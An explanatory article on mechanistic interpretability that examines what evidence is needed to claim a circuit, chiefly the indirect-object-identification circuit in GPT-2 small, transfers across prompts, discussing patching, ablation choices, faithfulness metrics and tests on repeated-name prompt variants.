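# Evidence needed to claim that a language-model circuit transfers across prompts

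## What a circuit is and what it means for one to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of neural networks produce their behaviour. Much of this work on language models is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given task, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

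Researchers usually look for a circuit on prompts built from a few sentence patterns, then describe what they found as the model's way of doing the task. That description extends to prompts they did not test, which the model may handle with other components or with the same components in other roles. To say that a circuit transfers across prompts is to claim that the finding still holds when the prompts are reworded. That claim has several versions, and telling them apart requires some understanding of what a language model consists of and how researchers intervene on it.

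### The model as a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks) then read the stream and add their output to it, so later components can use what earlier ones added. Attention heads move information between positions by drawing on earlier tokens to different degrees and writing the result at the current position. MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the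 next token.

Because everything passes through the shared stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The heads and MLP layers are its nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The site of an intervention is where a researcher intervenes, which can be a layer, a component or a direction in the stream, at a given token position.

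### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit of this kind comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. They studied GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a task they called indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The wrong name, "John", is the subject, and it occurs twice. Three steps are enough to solve the task:

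1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that match these steps. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one and write a signal that the name is a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the prompt, where they read that signal and make the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

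Four further classes bring the total to 26 heads. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide a second route for detecting the repeated name. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, for reasons that remain unclear. Backup Name Mover Heads normally do little, but take over the copying when researchers remove the regular Name Movers. The circuit includes 1.1% of the model's pairs of attention head and token position.

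The prompts came from 15 templates, which are fixed sentences with slots, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to A". Wang and colleagues filled the slots from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, and they also used each template with the first two names in the opposite order. This yields millions of distinct prompts, but all 15 templates introduce the two people side by side as "B and A", repeat one of the names later, and end in "to". The researchers also used the same 15 templates to find the circuit and to score it. Template coverage includes both the number of templates tested, which is 15 here, and the number held out from discovery, which is zero.

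Researchers still use IOI as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, partly because the task's single-token answers are easy to score and its templates vary in controlled ways.

### Patching and ablation

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. The preprint *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the researcher gives the model a clean prompt, such as the one about Mary and John, and saves its internal activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the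 value saved from the clean run. If the output moves from "John" towards "Mary", that site carries information about who gave the drink. The prompt that supplies the activation is called the source prompt, and the one that receives it is called the target prompt.

Patching can also go in the other direction. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If component C needs the right input from both A and B, denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If C needs the right input from only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone has no effect, because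 the other still provides the right input.

GPT-2 small contains something close to the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, performance dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Anyone who ran only this test would have wrongly concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. In the example above, both prompts call for a name, so patching does not detect components that establish "a name comes next", because they give the same output in both runs. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names would reveal different components from one that swaps the giver. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a patching result holds for the distribution of prompts used to obtain it and does not establish how the model behaves on other prompts. On this view, researchers always have to test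 transfer separately.

Path patching is a refinement in which the changed activation reaches only one chosen receiver instead of everything downstream. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits to the Name Movers, then to the S-Inhibition Heads, and so on.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on the output's usual level. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, which amounts to noising. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it and see what the circuit can still do.

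Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, with averages from prompts that had three different names and no duplicate. They averaged within each template so that the replacement kept the sentence's grammar and lost only the information about which name was the duplicate. They also left all MLP layers in place. These choices matter for transfer because anyone who runs the circuit on a new template must compute new averages, and the score will depend partly on how they do so.

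### Logit difference

To measure the effect of a patch or an ablation, most IOI experiments use the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means that the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The exponential of the difference is the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

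The invented figures below show how the measure works in a denoising experiment, and one way in which it can mislead.

| Run | logit(Mary) | logit(John) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted prompt | 11.5 | 15.0 | −3.5 |
| Corrupted, patched at site 1 | 14.3 | 15.0 | −0.7 |
| Corrupted, patched at site 2 | 11.5 | 12.2 | −0.7 |

The gap between the clean and the corrupted run is 7.0, and each patch closes 2.8 of it, or 40%. The patch at site 1 raises the score of the right answer, while the patch at site 2 only lowers the score of the wrong one. A patch that damaged the model without carrying any information about Mary could also lower that score. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference to the other common measures, partly because each component adds to it roughly linearly, but they warn about this false positive and advise checking the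 two logits separately.

Logit difference can also be used to measure a whole circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the 26 heads except the MLP layers, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, and they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Later work found that this figure depends on how the ablation is done.

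### Three claims that share a name

The transfer claim that sounds weakest is that the same circuit also works on new prompts. To test it, researchers keep the components they found on the old prompts, ablate the rest, and check whether those components alone reproduce the full model's behavior on new prompts. The new prompts should come from held-out templates, because putting new names in an old template tests very little. The full model must also be able to do the task on the new prompts, since otherwise it has no successful behavior for the circuit to reproduce.

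A circuit's score should also be compared with a matched random baseline, which is the scores of random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. If many of these sets score nearly as well, the circuit's high score doesn't show that its heads are especially important for the task. A high average score is not enough either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, cites evidence that performance varies widely between prompts within a task, so a circuit can approximate the model well on average but badly on any given prompt.

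A different claim is that researchers will find the same circuit if they repeat the discovery procedure on new prompts. The evidence is the structural overlap between the two results, often measured by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 26 heads that share 20 have an index of 20/32, or 0.63. Whether this is high depends on the range of scores one could expect. Two random sets of 26 from the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would share about five and score around 0.10. The realistic ceiling is the score for two searches on fresh samples from the same templates, which may not agree perfectly either.

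Overlap also depends on the threshold for including a component in the circuit. Wang and colleagues chose their eight Backup Name Movers by requiring an effect of more than 2% on the logit difference, a cut-off they called arbitrary. If a head's effect were 2.1% on one template and 1.9% on the next, that difference would count as a structural change.

The third claim, state transfer, is that when researchers move an activation from one prompt into another, the model performs the source prompt's computation in the new setting. In an example from the appendix to the IOI paper, researchers replaced the output of the four S-Inhibition Heads with their output on a prompt that had other names and the repeated name in first place, such as "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". In the target prompt, "Mary" came first and "John" was the repeated name. The mean logit difference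 fell from 3.55 to −1.96, which means that the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" on average.

The source prompt does not contain "John", so the patch cannot have copied that answer from it. The heads' output seems to indicate the position that the Name Movers should avoid. The name to avoid came first in the source prompt, and the first name in the target prompt was "Mary".

Testing state transfer requires a source and a target with different right answers, a prediction made beforehand of what the patched model will output, and controls. A wrong-site control makes the same intervention outside the circuit to measure how large an effect arises anyway. A source control patches from prompts that lack the relevant difference. Wang and colleagues ran a source control one step earlier in the circuit, on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Sources with altered name positions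 produced at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-Inhibition Heads had produced, while sources with other names in the same positions produced less than 8%. Source and target shared a sentence frame in all these experiments, so the results support state transfer across names and name order but don't show whether it holds across templates.

### Why one claim does not establish another

A circuit can reproduce the model's behavior on new prompts even if a search on those prompts would find a different circuit. The extreme case is the whole model taken as its own circuit, which is perfectly faithful on every prompt but doesn't show which parts matter. A less trivial case is redundancy, where a model runs two separate subcircuits in parallel and either is enough to produce the behavior. Each will pass the faithfulness test by itself, and a search may return one on some prompts and the other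 on others.

Wang and colleagues similarly found that a circuit with half of the 26 heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the circuit with all 26. Further knockouts, however, showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) cite more recent arguments that several distinct circuits may match the same behaviour equally well.

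Perfect overlap also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A second search may return the identical 26 heads because they are again the only ones above the threshold. But on the new template, the other 118 heads might each contribute slightly less than the threshold and still have a large combined effect, so the 26 heads alone would have poor faithfulness.

The two results together do not establish state transfer either, because the same heads could do the same job in two prompts while encoding the information differently. Wang and colleagues expect that the pointer in their circuit mostly encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. If so, an activation copied from a short sentence into a longer one would point to the wrong word, even though the circuit works well in both.

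A successful state transfer does not identify a circuit. If a researcher overwrites the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer, the model will give exactly the source prompt's prediction, whatever the two prompts are about, because the logits depend only on that state. This intervention copies an answer the model has already computed, and the heads that compute the answer could be entirely different in the two prompts.

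### No agreed protocol

Researchers have no standard procedure for supporting any of these claims. According to Sharkey and colleagues, circuit studies commonly judge their results by three criteria from the IOI paper: faithfulness, minimality (the circuit contains nothing unnecessary), and completeness (it leaves out nothing that the model uses). Individual studies add tests of their own.

The IOI circuit fails the hardest version of the completeness test. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. More importantly for transfer, Wang and colleagues computed all three criteria on the discovery templates, so a circuit could meet all of them and still fail on a new sentence frame.

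Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly conflated hypotheses with conclusions, and they list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false. They also note that papers usually present only the final account of a circuit, without the cycle of guessing and testing that led to it. This makes claims of transfer especially hard to judge, because a reader cannot tell how many prompt formats the researchers tried before they settled on the published ones.

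In a position paper calling for a public system of continuous review, Lan and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. Their main example comes from small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism these networks use. A third study found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made the two studies impossible to compare.

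One example guideline is to evaluate findings across several prompt templates, datasets and random seeds. Another is that perturbations outside a circuit should not reproduce its effect. A third is that a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour within a small tolerance fixed in advance. The guidelines do not specify how small the tolerance should be or how many templates are enough, and they are offered as material for discussion.

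*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review written for statisticians, also reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests a measure of the "variance explained" by a circuit, modelled on R² in regression. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, also argues for standardised evaluation and proposes a framework with five dimensions. For now, researchers choose the number of templates, the tolerance and the thresholds for each study, so readers have to check all three before comparing transfer claims.

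## How the score of one published circuit depends on the way it is measured

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit depends partly on how they measured it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit and the model the same and changed only the measurement. Small changes shifted the score substantially, in one case to nearly 150%. To show that a circuit transfers, researchers compare its scores on old and new prompts, and that comparison means little if the measurement procedure also changed.

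### Six choices behind one percentage

The 87% is the circuit's average logit difference as a percentage of the full model's:

logit difference recovered = (circuit's average logit difference ÷ model's average logit difference) × 100

A score of 100% means the circuit and the model favor the right name equally on average. Above 100%, the circuit favors it more strongly than the model does, and below zero, the circuit favors the wrong name.

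Before anyone can compute this figure, they have to settle six things about the ablation:

1. How finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons).
2. Whether to ablate nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output.
3. What to put in place of the ablated activation.
4. Whether to ablate at every token position or only at some.
5. Whether to start from a clean prompt and destroy information, or from a corrupted prompt and restore it.
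6. Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on these points and found that no two matched on all of them. Published faithfulness scores are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers use the same word for them.

### Nodes, edges and token positions

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads joined by particular edges, but they tested it by ablating heads. The heads left intact keep all their connections to one another, including some that the published circuit leaves out, such as the link from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers. The 87% is therefore the score of a somewhat larger circuit than the one in the paper.

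When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the average recovery was close to 150%, according to a blog post with the same title as their paper. That average comes from a plot of per-prompt scores, so it is not strictly comparable with the 87%, but in the same plot node ablation gave substantially lower scores than edge ablation. Together, the edges outside the circuit seem to reduce the model's preference for the right name, so ablating them raises recovery above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that the edge test that distinguishes token positions best represents what Wang and colleagues claimed.

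Token positions matter as well. Ablating at every position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.

The same changes had different effects on another circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak studied a four-layer model without MLPs that completes argument names in Python docstrings. They reported that their circuit got 58% of prompts right, against 56% for the full model. They too ablated nodes, and they ignored token positions. Taking positions into account made this circuit's score drop sharply, and ablating edges would have given them much less confidence in it, at least with the resampled activations they used. Because the effects differ between circuits, no fixed correction converts a node score into an edge score, and researchers have to measure both.

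### What replaces the ablated activation

Miller and colleagues found that resample ablation gave the IOI circuit lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes, but not when they ablated edges. A resampled activation introduces content specific to another prompt, unlike a mean over many prompts.

A circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. With everything mean-ablated, the model picks the right sport about 33% of the time, which is chance. With everything resample-ablated, it scores 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and pushes the model towards that answer. The circuit also fell to 0% under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where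 the recall happens, not to find a complete circuit.

Even "mean ablation" does not fully specify the method. The IOI score rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts that went into the mean, and the blog post reports that averaging about four prompts reproduced the 87%. It suggests that a mean over a few prompts is noisy and still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, as a resampled activation would, while a mean over a larger sample only erases the information. The small number may have been an accident, since the public code appears to divide the requested number of prompts among all the templates. Prompts in which the repeated name comes first also scored consistently higher than prompts in which it comes second.

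Miller and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from two tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from programs instead of training, so the true algorithms were known. One computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses an edge that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation preserves this information and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the edge essential. Earlier work had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested three search algorithms that used resample ablation, and they performed fairly poorly. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both the definition and the search, all three algorithms recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

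So the ablation partly determines the task. In a transfer test, the replacement values for the new template need to come from the same kind of corruption and the same number of prompts as those for the old one. Otherwise the test changes the task as well as the wording.

### Averaging before or after dividing

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Miller and colleagues instead divided on each prompt and then averaged the ratios, which gave substantially higher percentages for the IOI circuit. The invented cases below, with two prompts each, show what either method can miss. The last column divides the average absolute gap between circuit and model by the model's average logit difference, so a perfect score is 0.

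| | Model | Circuit | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Average gap ÷ model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4 and 4 | 6 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Case B | 7.9 and 0.1 | 6.9 and 1.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0.25 |

In case A the circuit is too high by half on one prompt and too low by half on the other, so the errors cancel. Averaging the ratios instead also gives 1.0. In case B the circuit is closer to the model on both prompts, with gaps of 1 instead of 2, but the average of ratios is nearly 6, almost entirely because the ratio on the second prompt is 1.1 ÷ 0.1 = 11.

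The ratio of averages can also become very large if the model gets the task right about as often as wrong. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1.01 and −0.99, and the circuit's are 1 and 1. The model's average is 0.01, so the ratio of averages is 100, while the average of ratios is close to zero. The blog post gives a more extreme example. GPT-2 small doesn't have this problem on the original IOI prompts, where its average logit difference is 3.56, but it may on a new template that it handles badly.

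*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the IOI paper's three criteria sound reasonable in words but can give counterintuitive results when written as formulas.

### When the model's own effect is close to zero

Miller and colleagues found huge differences between single prompts. Some scored over 10,000%. Two years later, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a preprint from June 2026, looked for the cause. They define faithfulness for a pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted:

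effect = score on the clean prompt − score on the corrupted prompt

faithfulness = circuit's effect ÷ model's effect

unfaithfulness = |1 − faithfulness|

The score can be a difference in logits or in probabilities. The formula behind the 87% figure divides the circuit's score by the model's score on the clean prompt. A second formula first subtracts the model's score on the corrupted prompt from both, so the two can give different percentages for identical outputs. Suppose the model scores 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 3 on the clean prompt. The circuit then recovers 3/4, or 75%, by the first formula and 7/8, or 87.5%, by the second.

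Both formulas divide by a quantity that can be small. If the circuit misses by 1 on a prompt where the model's effect is 5, its unfaithfulness is 0.2. If the model's effect is 0.1, the same miss gives an unfaithfulness of 10.

Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice using subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue a phrase such as "The keys from the cabinets" with a plural verb. Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, so scores might vary because the averaged circuit suits some prompts better than others. Wu and colleagues first ruled this out by searching for a separate circuit on every prompt and finding that the scores still varied widely. Unfaithfulness reached 20 on one prompt, although most prompts from the same template scored well. The score for this prompt also changed erratically with circuit size, from 0.267 with 31 edges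 to around 80 with more.

The very bad scores came mostly from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero. Wu and colleagues then stopped dividing by that effect and looked at the raw gap between circuit and model. The raw gap instead tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger. These trends held up well on IOI and on a task about comparing years, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme scores mostly reflect the division, and call the variation between prompts "largely benign".

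Wu and colleagues also give a reason why relative scores get worse as the effect shrinks. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, the important edges contribute much more, while the many unimportant ones change little, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. As an invented example, suppose the edges outside the circuit contribute 1.2 out of an effect of 10 on one prompt, and 0.8 out of an effect of 2 on another. If contributions add up, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.88 on the first prompt and 0.60 on the second, although the absolute error is smaller on the second.

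A circuit may therefore score worse on a new template only because the model responds more weakly to that template, which would be a poor reason to say that the circuit does not transfer. But calling the lower score "benign" is a little generous, because the same number of edges does account for a smaller share of what the model does on prompts that draw a weak response.

### Hidden failure or harmless noise

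Because of this variation, Miller and colleagues warn that a good average may come from very high and very low scores that balance out. They ask researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Arithmetic supports Wu and colleagues' account of the extreme values. To score 10,000% on a prompt with the typical logit difference of 3.56, the circuit would have to produce a logit difference of 356, which is not plausible. Nearly all such scores must therefore come from prompts where the model barely prefers one name over the other.

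Ordinary variation in the model's effect may widen the middle of the score distribution a little, but it is unlikely to account for all of the spread there. Miller and colleagues report interquartile ranges, which cover the middle half of the prompts, of up to 50 percentage points. A few extreme values don't affect this measure, and near-zero effects are probably rare in IOI. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, said in an online comment that the standard deviation of the model's logit difference was around 30% of its mean. If the logit differences roughly follow a bell curve, zero is more than three standard deviations below the mean, and only about one prompt in a thousand comes close to it.

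A test that does not divide by the model's logit difference gave a similar result. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuit and model differ most, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Because the search looked for the worst cases, it does not establish how common they are. KL divergence also covers every token in the vocabulary, so a circuit can do badly on it while still ranking the two names in an IOI prompt correctly.

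The two positions also rest on different circuits. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand, while Wu and colleagues tested circuits that an algorithm chose by scoring edges. The result from Wu and colleagues makes it likely that the most extreme IOI scores are harmless, but it doesn't show that the hand-built circuit's ordinary misses are harmless too. Both teams used models that predate 2025, including GPT-2 small.

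They also disagree about averaging. The blog post calls the average of ratios the more natural metric, but Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages for two reasons. Search algorithms usually add up an edge's scores over all prompts, so a measure based on sums matches the search's objective. Sums also give little weight to prompts with a weak effect, where a large ratio is uninformative. Both reasons are fair, but neither helps with case A above, where the ratio of averages is perfect even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt. The measure in the last column of the table avoids both this problem and the problem with weak-effect prompts, because gaps cannot cancel and no single prompt supplies the denominator. A plot of the raw gap for each prompt would be better still.

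### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

A researcher also has to choose what to measure at the model's output. Zhang and Nanda, whose work Miller and colleagues discuss, compared logit difference with probability as metrics for activation patching. The two metrics can give very different impressions of a patch's effect, because probability changes little near 0 and 1 even when the logit difference changes a lot.

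On a prompt with the model's average logit difference of 3.56, the right name has a probability of 0.972 if only the two names are considered. A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference gives the right name a probability of 0.957, which is 98% of the model's. A circuit at 150% gives it 0.995, which is 102% of the model's. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would think both circuits nearly perfect.

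When the probability is near zero, the same flattening can hide components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Suppose a corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5, and patching in one head lowers it to −4.6. That drop of 1.1 is easy to see, but the probability falls only from 0.03 to 0.01, which a researcher could dismiss as negligible.

Logit difference ignores every token except the chosen two, so a circuit can keep "Mary" well ahead of "John" while some third word outranks both. KL divergence would detect this, but Wu and colleagues got infinite values with Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some very small probabilities to zero. Accuracy, the share of prompts with the right answer, is easy to understand but uninformative when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

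### Where to draw the line

There are several ways to decide whether a circuit's score is good enough, and each can pass a circuit that should fail.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how models from 124 million to 7 billion parameters close the right number of parentheses in code. They counted a circuit as faithful if its average score on the test prompts reached a fixed cut-off of 0.9. Circuits of very different sizes passed. In GPT-2 small, a single attention head at one token position was enough for the simplest version of the task, while GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 such head-position pairs for a slightly harder version. Every circuit kept all the feed-forward layers, which may account for most of the score in the smallest circuits. Measuring the score with no heads at all would show whether they do.

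The circuit's score also depends on the formula. Rai and colleagues divided the right token's logit by the highest logit in the same run, then measured how much of the gap between the corrupted run and the full model the circuit closes. Suppose the highest logit is 15 in both the corrupted run and the circuit, and the right token's logit is 11.5 in the corrupted run and 14.7 in the circuit. The ratios are then about 0.77 and 0.98, and the full model's ratio is 1 because it ranks the right token first. The circuit scores 0.91 and passes, although it still ranks a wrong token first. A circuit that ranks the right token first always scores exactly 1, even if its lead over the next token is ten times the model's.

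When a formula has no upper limit, a rule of "at least 0.9" also accepts circuits that score well above 1. The edge version of the IOI circuit, at nearly 150%, would pass. So would a circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which scored 3.48 on one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence in the small model Pythia-70m. The cut-off should be a range around 1, such as 0.9 to 1.1. A separate rule for single prompts is also needed, because case A would fall within that range.

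**Leaving out prompts with a tiny effect** prevents extreme scores, but it also removes the prompts on which the model is least sure, which may be the ones where the circuit fails. On a new template that is difficult for the model, this rule might discard most of the prompts and produce a high score from the easy ones that remain. Readers therefore need to know how many prompts were removed from each template. The minimum effect should also be the same number of logits on every template, because a minimum set relative to each template's average would be too lenient on templates with weak effects.

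A researcher can base the cut-off on controls by measuring the effects of interventions that should not matter, such as ablating random heads, and accepting only effects larger than 95% of those. This cut-off comes from data, but the result depends on which controls are used. If most of the random heads come from layers that don't influence the task, almost any head from an active layer will pass. The number of tests also matters, because testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 95% level would produce about seven false positives even if no head did anything special. An effect can also be larger than nearly all the controls and still explain little of the model's behaviour.

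Another measure is whether an intervention flips the model's preference from one name to the other. Flips are easy to interpret, but the change needed to produce one depends on the initial logit difference between the names. Lowering the difference by 0.2 flips a prompt that starts at 0.1, while lowering it from 3.5 to 0.1 removes 97% of the difference but doesn't count as a flip. An intervention can also cause a flip by damaging the model. A stricter test specifies the expected answer in advance and requires the model to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary.

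**A curve over circuit sizes.** A benchmark can add edges in order of importance, plot faithfulness at each circuit size, and score the whole curve. The area under the curve favours methods that reach high faithfulness with few edges, but faithfulness above 1 at some sizes can offset low faithfulness at others. The area between the curve and the ideal value of 1 avoids this by counting deviations in both directions. Both areas still depend on the range of sizes. Faithfulness approaches 1 as a circuit grows into the whole model, so including many large circuits improves every method's score. Two methods can also have the same area even if only one finds a faithful circuit at the size a paper interprets.

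The curves are not always smooth either. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms*, faithfulness moved closer to 1 as the threshold for including components fell, but with some reversals. Wu and colleagues deal with this by giving each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger one. This prevents a researcher from picking a size that scores well by chance, but on single prompts it also gives great weight to any size at which the ratio becomes extremely large.

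Researchers have to set all of these rules before they see the results. Miller and colleagues compare nodes with edges, mean with resampled values, and two treatments of token positions, which gives eight ways to score the IOI circuit. The two orders of averaging make it sixteen. Someone who has seen all sixteen scores can nearly always find a combination and a cut-off that make the circuit pass on the new prompts, or fail if that is the more interesting result. Readers could not tell the published score from one produced by a single test chosen in advance.

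Researchers may also relax a rule for practical reasons, rather than to get a particular result. Rai and colleagues kept only altered prompts on which the model preferred the altered answer, but relaxed this filter wherever it left no prompts, because they wanted a baseline for every model that could do the task. Wu and colleagues chose circuit sizes at which average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it did not fall below 0.2 even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, so they used the 6,000-edge circuits. Both papers disclose the exception, and neither paper's main claim depends on it. In a transfer test, unfamiliar templates are the most likely to need such an exception, so the plan should state beforehand whether a template that cannot meet the rule counts as a failure or as no result.

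## Running the same circuit on prompts it was not found with

Wang and colleagues tested a new kind of prompt in 2022, but only on the full model, not on the circuit. They reasoned that if GPT-2 small predicts the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. So they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause of prompts about John and Mary. The mean logit difference between the right and wrong names fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

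This result is good evidence for the circuit, because the prediction was about the whole model and could be tested without ablation. But if the model followed the three-step algorithm, it should have failed more often. Both names occur more than once in these prompts, so discarding every repeated name would leave none, yet the model still preferred Mary on about three quarters of them. Wang and colleagues left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to future work.

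### Repeating the name that is the right answer

In their preprint *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the unchanged IOI circuit on ordinary IOI prompts and two variants. DoubleIO prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before the last clause, so both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts add a further sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. If the circuit suppresses whichever name occurs most often, it should output "John" on TripleIO prompts.

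For each variant, Nainani and colleagues wrote new templates and generated 200 prompts. The table lists the mean logit differences, their ratio (the faithfulness score), and, in the last column, the raw gap between them.

| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness | Circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | −0.365 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | +0.604 |
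| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | +1.947 |

Each extra "Mary" lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. The circuit's performance hardly changes, and it is slightly better on TripleIO than on the prompts the circuit was found with. The raw gap between the circuit and the model is also more than five times as large on TripleIO as on base prompts, so the high ratios don't come only from dividing by a small number. With a cut-off of "at least 0.9", the circuit would narrowly fail on its own prompts but pass on both variants.

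The model's score also depends on how the extra sentence is worded. DoubleIO makes nearly the same change as the 2022 test, but the model's mean logit difference is 2.118 on DoubleIO and was 1.23 on the 2022 test. Nainani and colleagues write that the model predicts Mary about 89% of the time on DoubleIO, but this figure appears to be the mean logit difference converted into a probability. It is not comparable with the 23.4% error rate, which Wang and colleagues got by counting prompts.

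### How the ablation gives away the answer

The circuit does so well on the variants because of the way researchers run a circuit by itself. On a DoubleIO prompt, this works as follows:

1. In the full model, both names have a second occurrence, so the heads that detect repeats can send a signal from the second "Mary" as well as from the second "John".
2. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) divides its attention between these two positions. The instruction to avoid a name therefore applies partly to Mary, and her lead shrinks.
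3. The published circuit includes the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads only at the second "John". On the original prompts no other name occurred twice, and paths from other words had little effect.
4. Mean ablation of everything outside the circuit therefore wipes out the signal from the second "Mary".
5. Only the signal about John is left. Head 8.6 attends mostly to the second "John", the Name Movers avoid him, and the circuit answers "Mary" however often her name occurs.

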